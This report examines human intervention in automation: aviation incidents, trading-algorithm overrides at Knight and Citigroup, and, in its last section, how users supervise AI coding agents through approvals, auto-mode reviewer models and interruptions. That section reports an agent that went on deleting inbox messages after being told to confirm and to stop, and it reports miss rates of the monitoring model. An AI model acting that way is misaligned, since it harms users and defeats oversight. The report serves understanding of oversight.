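People who argue that pilots intervene constantly usually cite malfunctions first. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights and record threats and errors. PARC/CAST found from LOSA data that aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20% of normal flights. Malfunctions were also involved in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed and in 15% of the accidents.

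From that 20%, NASA researchers derived a much larger number. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), which a NASA team wrote for the magazine of the North American pilots' union, puts it at more than 157,000: pilots intervened to keep flights safe that many times for every accident to which human error contributed. The inputs appear in a talk by a NASA psychologist, Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. There were 244 million jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and 388 accidents. Holbrook assumed that human error played a part in 80% of the accidents and that pilots managed malfunctions on 20% of the other flights. The calculation then runs as follows:

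Accidents involving human error = 388 × 0.8 ≈ 310

Flights without an accident = 244,000,000 − 388 = 243,999,612

Flights on which pilots managed a malfunction = 243,999,612 × 0.2 ≈ 48,800,000

Ratio = 48,800,000 ÷ 310 ≈ 157,400

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio depends very little on what pilots do. It is a quarter (20% divided by 80%) of the number of safe flights per accident, about 629,000. If pilots had managed malfunctions on only 1% of flights, the ratio would still be nearly 7,900. Holbrook took the 80% from the top of a range of 70% to 80% that covers both civil and military accidents. Using 70% would raise the ratio to about 180,000, so choosing 80% does not inflate the claim.

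The 20% figure is a bigger problem. PARC/CAST counted flights on which a malfunction was a threat, but Holbrook's slide says pilots intervene to manage malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, and Holbrook and colleagues write of malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". This reading has some basis, because PARC/CAST also wrote that pilots regularly manage malfunctions through procedures and checklists, but the 20% doesn't count those actions. The ALPA article goes further and says these interventions kept the flights safe. That would be true only if the flights would otherwise have become unsafe, and nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million would have. The calculation also assumes that the observed flights resembled all jet flights worldwide over ten years.

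Even if the 20% were an exact count of interventions, managing a malfunction is different from overruling an autopilot. If a pump fails, the crew may work through a checklist while the autopilot flies normally, and may even rely on it more than usual. When Holbrook's team interviewed pilots about how they handle difficult situations, one strategy they described was letting the autopilot fly while they dealt with other tasks.

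Holbrook called the calculation a thought experiment, and as one it is a fair response to arguments like Uber's in 2016. Uber concluded from the share of accidents involving pilot error that full autonomy would be safest. That argument leaves out the flights on which something went wrong and a pilot dealt with it. The 157,000 figure shows that there could be many such flights, but it doesn't show how many accidents pilots prevented or how often they overrode the automation.

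### What crews add when systems fail

A simulator avoids part of this problem because researchers can give many crews the same failure. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, 2017) describes such an experiment, run jointly by NASA and the FAA. The researchers said that hardly any quantitative data existed on how many accidents crews avert. They used a Boeing 737-800 simulator certified to Level D, the highest standard, and simulated six failures and other abnormal events, including a leak in the hydraulic system that powers the controls. Separate groups of pilots flew as a normal crew of two, as a reduced crew or alone.

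The design compares how well two pilots and one pilot handle the leak, so it measures only what the second pilot contributes. Testing the 157,000 claim would require a comparison with no pilot. Researchers would have to let the automation face the same failures unaided, and the 737 wasn't built to fly without pilots.

In the 14 real accidents that Sarter and colleagues chose to study, crews knew when to depart from standard procedures and checklists that didn't fit the circumstances, and they worked out solutions to entirely new problems by trial and error. PARC/CAST had noted a similar need to improvise, since some malfunctions have no checklist and some combinations of failures call for several at once. On a Malaysia Airlines 777 in 2005, a software fault let the flight computer and autopilot use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the crew had no specific instructions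 for the upset that followed.

Sarter and colleagues picked accidents in which pilots saved the situation, so their cases show what crews can do but not how often they do it. They note that researchers still need data on how pilots cope in daily operations and on flights with fewer pilots. PARC/CAST, which looked at accidents generally, also found less favorable evidence. In roughly a quarter of them, pilots were overconfident in the automation and in some cases reluctant to intervene.

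### The Boeing 737 MAX: a right without the means

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 show how a crew can have the authority and a working switch and still lose the aircraft. The system involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted, so it acted while pilots were flying by hand. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, explains that if a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

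Pilots could stop MCAS by using the electric trim switches on the control wheel to move the stabiliser back, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, they had to set two cut-out switches to CUTOUT. This also disabled their electric trim switches, so they had to move the stabiliser by hand with the trim wheel.

The first crew to face the fault, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, survived. One angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain moved the switches to CUTOUT and then back to normal, but the problem returned almost immediately. The captain cut the motor off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards, the captain told an engineer about warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design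 flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, found that the cockpit lacked a proper indication of the sensor error, so the crew could not record it and maintenance staff had less chance of finding the miscalibrated sensor.

A different crew took the same aircraft out on 29 October as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and each time the pilots trimmed it back up with the electric switches. They didn't fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had been overriding MCAS for most of the flight, but each override lasted only until the next activation, so a simple count of interventions would make the crew look more in control than they were.

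In its safety assessment, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised, all without exceptional skill or strength. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four categories. The category determines how demanding the safety requirements are.

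Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop, but the test left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the column also shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the crews got alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. It compared this with Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after a succession of failure messages that didn't help the crew find the cause.

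The gap between Boeing's assumptions and reality is clearest in the reaction times. ThePrint, reporting on KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), said Boeing assumed pilots would take one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reported that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond. Their response was to start trimming against MCAS. The crew that survived took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and shut MCAS off. The eight seconds is the fairer comparison with Boeing's assumption, but the longer time matters more for survival because only the cut-out switches stopped MCAS from reactivating.

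Delay also made the aircraft harder to control. AirInsight lists a KNKT finding that repeated MCAS activations without enough trim in response could make the column too heavy for the pilot to control the aircraft with it alone. Boeing had assumed that the column would be enough. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator trials had included MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it could, but the KNKT found that the trials never reached the limit of 2.5 degrees. By either account, Boeing hadn't reproduced what the Lion Air crews faced.

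The lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training also made it harder for crews to respond, according to the KNKT. On 7 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add an expanded procedure to the flight manual. The procedure described the signs of the fault and required pilots to set the switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same problem shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. One sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the other. The captain countered the first nose-down input only partly and the second one fully, but the aircraft was still out of trim. This time the crew recognised the fault and chose the right control, the cut-out switches. They discussed the switches, and the flight data are consistent with their using them.

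Cutting power to the electric trim wasn't enough, because the stabiliser was still set nose-down. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level, and the electric trim switches that could have relieved them no longer worked. That left the trim wheel, and the NTSB's account doesn't establish whether they tried to turn it or could have. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the cutout switches were no longer at CUTOUT. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

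The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, so some details of both flights may be incomplete, but the main lesson doesn't depend on those details. Either crew could override MCAS, but the control that stopped it also removed the easiest way to undo what it had already done.

### When the pilot must obey the machine

When there is a risk of collision, the rules generally require pilots to follow an automated system rather than override it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft and, if it calculates that one poses a collision risk, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". According to a summary of the international rule by OPSGROUP, which shares information among flight crews and operators, pilots must follow the advisory unless doing so would expose the aircraft to something more dangerous, such as terrain or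 a stall.

The rule matters because the two aircraft depend on each other. In 2002 a DHL cargo plane and a Russian-built charter collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. The charter's crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while their TCAS was issuing a command to climb. The cargo plane's crew had also descended, following their own TCAS command.

Even so, pilots often don't fly the advisories correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol, reached this conclusion from radar recordings of the busiest part of European airspace. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that in the Eurocontrol analysis of a 12-month period, crews followed 38% of advisories correctly, and in 34% of cases the aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction. According to FlightGlobal,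 compliance with "climb" and "descend" instructions never exceeded 30%, and about half the pilots who received them did not climb or descend fast enough.

The failure rate depends partly on how Eurocontrol defined failure. Its presentation of the study, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), shows that it classed a response as "not followed" if the aircraft moved in the right direction but too slowly, so some of those crews were trying to comply. But Eurocontrol allowed a margin for error that FlightGlobal quotes it as calling "generous", and moving in the opposite direction would be a failure under any threshold. An earlier Eurocontrol study found a much lower failure rate. Fortune (2015) reported that roughly 25% of pilots in that study's sample of more than 800 flights failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The two studies may have scored responses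 differently, so the difference is poor evidence that compliance got worse. None of the incidents in the earlier sample ended in an accident, and Eurocontrol acknowledged that its later analysis was not well suited to judging whether incorrect responses had reduced safety.

The 38% figure does not imply an override rate of 62%, because radar records only what the aircraft did and only some of the wrong moves were overrides. A pilot who moves the wrong way may have obeyed a controller, misheard the instruction, been slow to react or decided that he could see the other aircraft and knew better.

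Compliance rates also depend heavily on how compliance is measured. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports an experiment in which pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. The study also found that a training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Having the aircraft respond to the advisory automatically increased the number of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the advisory was a crossing climb, which takes the aircraft through the other one's altitude.

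## How traders intervene in trading algorithms

A trader who uses an algorithm decides what to buy or sell, picks the algorithm and its settings, and watches the results. Software decides when to send each order to the exchange and how large to make it. The trader can step in at several points, but most of the control comes from limits set before trading begins.

### From the trader's instruction to the exchange

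Two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London trading arm. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe in detail how traders intervene in trading algorithms, and they cover mostly the same systems.

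Suppose a trader wants to sell a basket of shares (many stocks at once). She types the order into an order management system, which compares it with preset limits. If the order breaches a limit set as a hard block, the system cancels it and she can't override the cancellation. If the limit is a soft block, she gets a warning that she can dismiss. She must then confirm the order on a final screen that shows its total value.

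The trader also chooses an execution algorithm. A common type, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), spreads the order over the day in proportion to how much of each stock usually trades at each hour. It splits the "parent" order into many small "child" orders, and a router sends them to the exchanges.

A trader can change an algorithm's settings while it runs. In November 2020 a Citigroup trader noticed that a hedge was taking too long to execute. The trader checked with a colleague, and they realised that the system was applying price limits to the orders. They removed the limits and the rest of the trade went through. The firm later traced the problem to a software release that had applied the limits by mistake.

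The system can also pause an order by itself, for example because the stock's price has moved too far since the order arrived. A support desk then decides whether to release it. The order stays suspended until someone acts, so the firm needs a person to resume trading rather than to stop it.

A trader ends the trade by cancelling the parent order, which stops the algorithm from producing child orders. A kill switch applies to all the orders of a desk, a client or the whole firm. The exchange can cancel orders too. The trader can reverse a completed sale only by buying the shares back at the current price.

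### Why the limits come first

In May 2021 a client's order sent one of Citigroup's systems into a loop that generated about 600 orders a second in a single stock. According to the PRA, the exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT support team asked the trading desk for approval and cancelled the parent order by hand, finishing by 14:45. By then the system had produced 1,066,493 child orders. If the rate was steady, roughly 650,000 of them came after the exchange noticed, and even a ten-second response would have let through about 6,000.

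A software limit can reject the second duplicate order before a person knows about the first, and it works even when nobody is at the desk. But somebody has to choose the threshold without knowing what the market will be like when the limit is needed, and check that the limit is still switched on. Citigroup had a control against duplicate orders. In January 2021 the business asked for some redundant checks to be disabled, and a bug disabled this one too. The staff monitoring the algorithm saw nothing, because their alerts depended on the same control.

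Manual correction can fail at much lower speeds. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price, so the two orders should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected the purchase for exceeding its €20 million limit on single orders. Staff split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, but the auction closed before they sent the second. They also didn't see until afterwards that the exchange had rejected the sale. Buying 2 million shares with no matching sale pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Citigroup then programmed the system to check orders against each exchange's size limit.

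Whether a trader can intervene in time depends on how fast the harm builds up compared with how fast someone can react. The number of orders per second is only a rough guide to this. A VWAP algorithm that sells over a whole day, for example, leaves time to notice a mistake.

### What the rules require

US rules concentrate on controls that work before an order reaches the market. Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside appropriate price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", and its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The rule as adopted doesn't mention a kill switch or specify when a person must intervene.

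*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), of which the UK keeps its own version, requires trading firms to have both limits on their algorithms and a way to cancel orders. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, Article 8 requires it to limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, because otherwise it couldn't cancel just one algorithm's orders.

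*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, answers a firm's question about whether it had to link all its systems so that a single button could cancel everything. ESMA described the duty in terms of the result, saying the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately in an emergency.

Article 12 covers only orders waiting at an exchange. Stopping the algorithm from sending new ones falls under Article 5, which requires firms' development and testing methods to ensure that an algorithm can be switched off where necessary in stressed markets. If a firm could only cancel waiting orders, its software would keep replacing them.

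The regulation also requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. Every year the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill switch, still work under heavy load, for instance with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. But Article 12 doesn't specify a loss, error rate or length of time that would oblige anyone to use the switch, so the firm decides when to use it.

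The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires that trading venues also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on their own servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's systems.

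Human oversight was weaker at some firms. The FCA found cases where firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls, and where the list of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate them. Some compliance staff poorly understood the controls, which limits their ability to challenge a trader. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that the regulator had required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances of progress.

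The review is reassuring about limits but contains little about intervention. The FCA examined the firms' self-assessments, validation reports and data, then held meetings. Its published findings don't mention kill switches, how long a firm takes to stop an algorithm, or how often anyone stops one.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, published more recent findings for 2026 in *Market Access Rule*. Some brokers had unreasonable capital thresholds for their trading desks, and some left certain aggressively priced orders out of their price controls. Others let an exchange or trading platform set their financial thresholds without taking part in the decision, although they remained responsible for those thresholds.

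Citigroup's internal auditors, whose reports the PRA summarises, came closer to examining how people used their powers. In June 2018 they warned that weaknesses in electronic trading could prevent the firm from effectively monitoring when somebody had activated a kill switch and when business had resumed. In August 2020 they reported that, in two trading systems in Europe, nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. They also found that the technology team still hadn't made a limit change six months after the business requested it.

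### Knight Capital: 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

The first chance to prevent the Knight disaster came days earlier, when the firm began installing the new software in stages on 27 July 2012. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. According to the SEC, Knight had stopped using the old code in 2003 but left it in place. In 2005 it moved the function that signalled when an order was complete, and didn't retest the old code afterwards. The new software reused the marker that had once switched the old code on. Seven servers would process an order carrying that marker correctly, but the eighth would run the old code.

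At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, pre-market orders triggered the first of the 97 warning e-mails. They contained the words "Power Peg disabled", which named the old code. Staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and anyone who read an e-mail and knew the name could have found the fault before it cost any money. Nobody used the e-mails to diagnose the problem, before or after the opening.

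The SEC doesn't say exactly when anyone identified the cause or when staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, so we can't split the 45 minutes into time spent diagnosing and time spent acting.

The fault was in the previous version of the software, so removing the new version multiplied the error. The removal was a sensible guess, because the failure began just after the new software was installed. Disconnecting the router would have been safer because it required no diagnosis.

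By the time the router was stopped, it had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, averaging about 1,500 trades a second. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, although Knight incurred it in full only on the positions it was left holding.

Disconnecting the router would also have caused problems, because it generally handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares and customers were waiting for their orders. This may be why staff tried to repair it while it was running, but the SEC does not give their reasons.

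Automatic limits could have made human intervention at Knight unnecessary. The firm had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. It did have a control that kept prices within 9.5% of the market, but this didn't apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 losses. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market-access rule.

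### Citigroup: a trader overrides the warnings

At Knight, people failed to stop a machine. At Citigroup on 2 May 2022, a machine tried to stop a person and he or she overrode it. (The regulators don't identify the trader.)

On a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The tool that could have built the basket wasn't available, so the trader entered it directly in the order management system, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion, over 7,600 times the intended size.

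The trader did check the field that normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus 1. It multiplied 58 million units by that price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the list, and it didn't give the size because of the same missing data. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all" without reading the list. The final confirmation screen did show the total, by now about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

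The FCA traced what happened to the basket at each stage:

| Stage | Orders removed or suspended | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | 349 | $444bn |
| After the hard blocks | 58 | 291 | $196bn |
| After the trading system rejected some orders | 7 | 284 | $189bn |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | 42 | $24.6bn |

The algorithm began selling at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's side correctly. The trader expected to see a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it was minus $800 million and falling fast. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the order sent to the algorithm, and it lost $48 million. Within the first five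 minutes of selling, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close.

The people whose job was to monitor trading didn't help. The staff who normally watched such orders were on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to another desk, which received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none. While prices fell, the covering staff phoned around the firm and read the newswires to find out why. A separate control team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

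The override allowed the harm, but human error was only part of the cause. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The block would have cancelled the whole order, but Citigroup had never installed it in London. The software let traders dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. The trader in the November 2020 incident had said that traders often got the pop-up warning because of problems with market data and price limits.

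People had also loosened the automatic limits before the incident. One control suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 the desk that ran the control raised its threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only 8 orders. Within two weeks, Citigroup had put the threshold back to 5%, cut the hard limit on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and added the missing block on baskets. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total.

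The algorithm's slow pace also helped. It was selling over the rest of the day, so although the correction took 14 minutes, more than 99% of the order had not yet traded. Knight's router traded too fast for a 14-minute correction to prevent most of the trades.

### How often traders intervene

There doesn't seem to be a reliable published figure for how often traders intervene at execution desks or at systematic funds, which trade by fixed models. Supervisors' reports don't give one either. Trading has no equivalent of the mortgage records that show how often US lenders depart from the software's recommendation.

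Even with full access to a firm's records, the override rate would depend heavily on what one counted. Citigroup's trader dismissed 646 soft warnings (711 minus 65) on one basket with one click, which could count as 646 overrides or as one. If overrides were divided by the number of child orders, which runs into the millions, almost any firm's rate would round to zero.

Firms mostly record changes and alerts. The European Commission's regulation requires them to log each material change to their trading software, including when it was made, what changed, who made it and who approved it. FINRA's guidance covers documenting the reasons for adjusting credit or capital thresholds and making sure that temporary adjustments are reversed. Trading systems also log rejected and suspended orders.

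These records can show frequent intervention without showing whether it was justified. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times, or roughly 70 times a month, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They didn't know they needed it. Thirty-one of the changes were increases. The PRA doesn't report how many quotes the system produced in that time or how many of the changes made sense.

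### When the New York floor closed

On 23 March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and moved to fully electronic trading. By then algorithms did most of the trading in US shares, and it was reasonable to suspect that the remaining floor traders had little effect on it. Some were brokers handling large orders for clients, and others worked for designated market makers, firms with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular stocks.

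*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) uses the closure of the trading floor as a natural experiment. It applies difference-in-differences, comparing the change in trading in affected stocks with the change over the same period in unaffected stocks, which removes the effect of shocks common to both. Without the floor, trading became more expensive, prices became more volatile and pricing errors grew. The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when a large volume of orders has to be matched at a single price and the task is most complex.

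That is good evidence that people still contributed something in a highly automated market. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because floor traders also negotiate, pass on information and decide when to commit their firm's money, and the study measures the combined effect of losing all of these. The floor also closed in the middle of the pandemic crash. If the crash affected NYSE stocks differently from the comparison stocks, the estimated effect of losing the traders would include part of that difference. The closure also did not remove people from the market altogether, because staff could still supervise their firms' algorithms from elsewhere.

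## How people supervise AI agents through approvals and interruptions

A trading algorithm does one narrow job, so a firm can write most of its limits as numbers. An AI agent chooses its own next step, which makes limits harder to write in advance. A coding agent fixing a bug might read twenty files, install a package and delete a folder, none of which the user mentioned. Most of what researchers know about supervising agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

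### From asking every time to never asking

The language model inside an agent relies on an ordinary program to carry out its actions. The model writes a request that names a tool, such as the command line or a browser, and describes what the tool should do. The program runs the tool and passes back the result. Before running the tool, the program can check the request against its rules and, if they require it, prompt the user for approval. The user can approve the action once, approve all actions of that kind from then on, or refuse.

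An approval prompt restrains an agent more reliably than an instruction in plain words, because the program enforces the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has settings that run from frequent prompts to none, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes:

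| Setting | What runs without a prompt | Who checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Reading and searching files | The user |
| Manual approval with "allow" rules | The same, plus the kinds of command the user has approved in advance | The user |
| Auto mode | Reading, searching, edits inside the project and narrowly pre-approved commands | A second AI model, which can block an action |
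| Bypass permissions | Everything | Nobody |

The "allow" rules are limits set in advance, but they can be very loose. Nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules, for example, let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

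In auto mode, the second model receives the user's messages and the action the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanation, so that explanation can't influence its decision. If the second model blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic released the mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as handing the final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

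Users can change the setting to suit the work. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, one engineer runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks in when he needs to. He switches back to reviewing by hand for work that affects other teams.

### Approving beforehand, or watching and interrupting

An agent waits for an answer to a permission prompt, but a running agent carries on unless somebody is watching and interrupts it.

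Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main source on how users divide their effort between approvals and interruptions. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, the service through which other firms build agents on its models. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but in the API data it saw only single tool calls, not the sequences they belonged to.

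Among new Claude Code users, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the user approved nothing by hand. Among experienced users it was more than 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

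Anthropic suggests that users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent as they gain experience, so less approval doesn't mean less supervision. A beginner who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, because she can steer the agent by refusing. An experienced user lets it run and steps in when something goes wrong.

The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. They are averages over accounts with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and Anthropic found more interruptions on complex tasks. People who dislike the product stop using it, so those who become experienced users are more likely to be people who like it. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the record of those turns would look the same whether they were watching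 and satisfied or not watching at all.

Longer turns are harder to supervise. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. API data suggest that supervision decreases as tasks get harder. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight but warns that the agent may not pause at the right moments. A user who relies on these pauses depends on the agent to notice when it needs help.

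### What a 97% approval rate means

In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic wrote that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The change is hard to interpret because the users, the models and the mix of prompts may all have changed. Both figures leave out actions that ran without a prompt, so users refused an even smaller share of everything the agent did.

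Most commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that many users approve commands by reflex, pointing out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits before starting work. That comparison shows that users will say no, but it's weak evidence about how closely they read commands, because a plan contains many choices to disagree with and users may reject it only to ask for revisions.

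Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

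The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but notes that it would still have let through the other 11%. The version in the Anthropic engineering post missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far at Anthropic. The company wrote in the post that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

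All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and outsiders can't check its logs. It published the 97% figure in the post where it announced fewer prompts and said that auto mode users ship about 25% more code changes.

### What outside researchers found

The closest independent check on the interruption rate is a Stanford study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. However, these users were early adopters, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

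The researchers also counted how often a user objected in the next message, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Users did so in 45.7% of turns, ten times as often as they interrupted. The figure is uncertain because a language model labelled the turns, though the team had first compared several models with human judgements. Counting interruptions alone would still miss most of the corrections. Users mostly let the agent finish before they object, which is soon enough to fix a badly written function but too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

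In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Still, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully is probably no higher than 47.7%.

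Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and distinguished checking the code an agent writes from checking the actions it takes while working. Code review can miss actions that leave no trace in the code, such as reading a password file. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could be due to chance.

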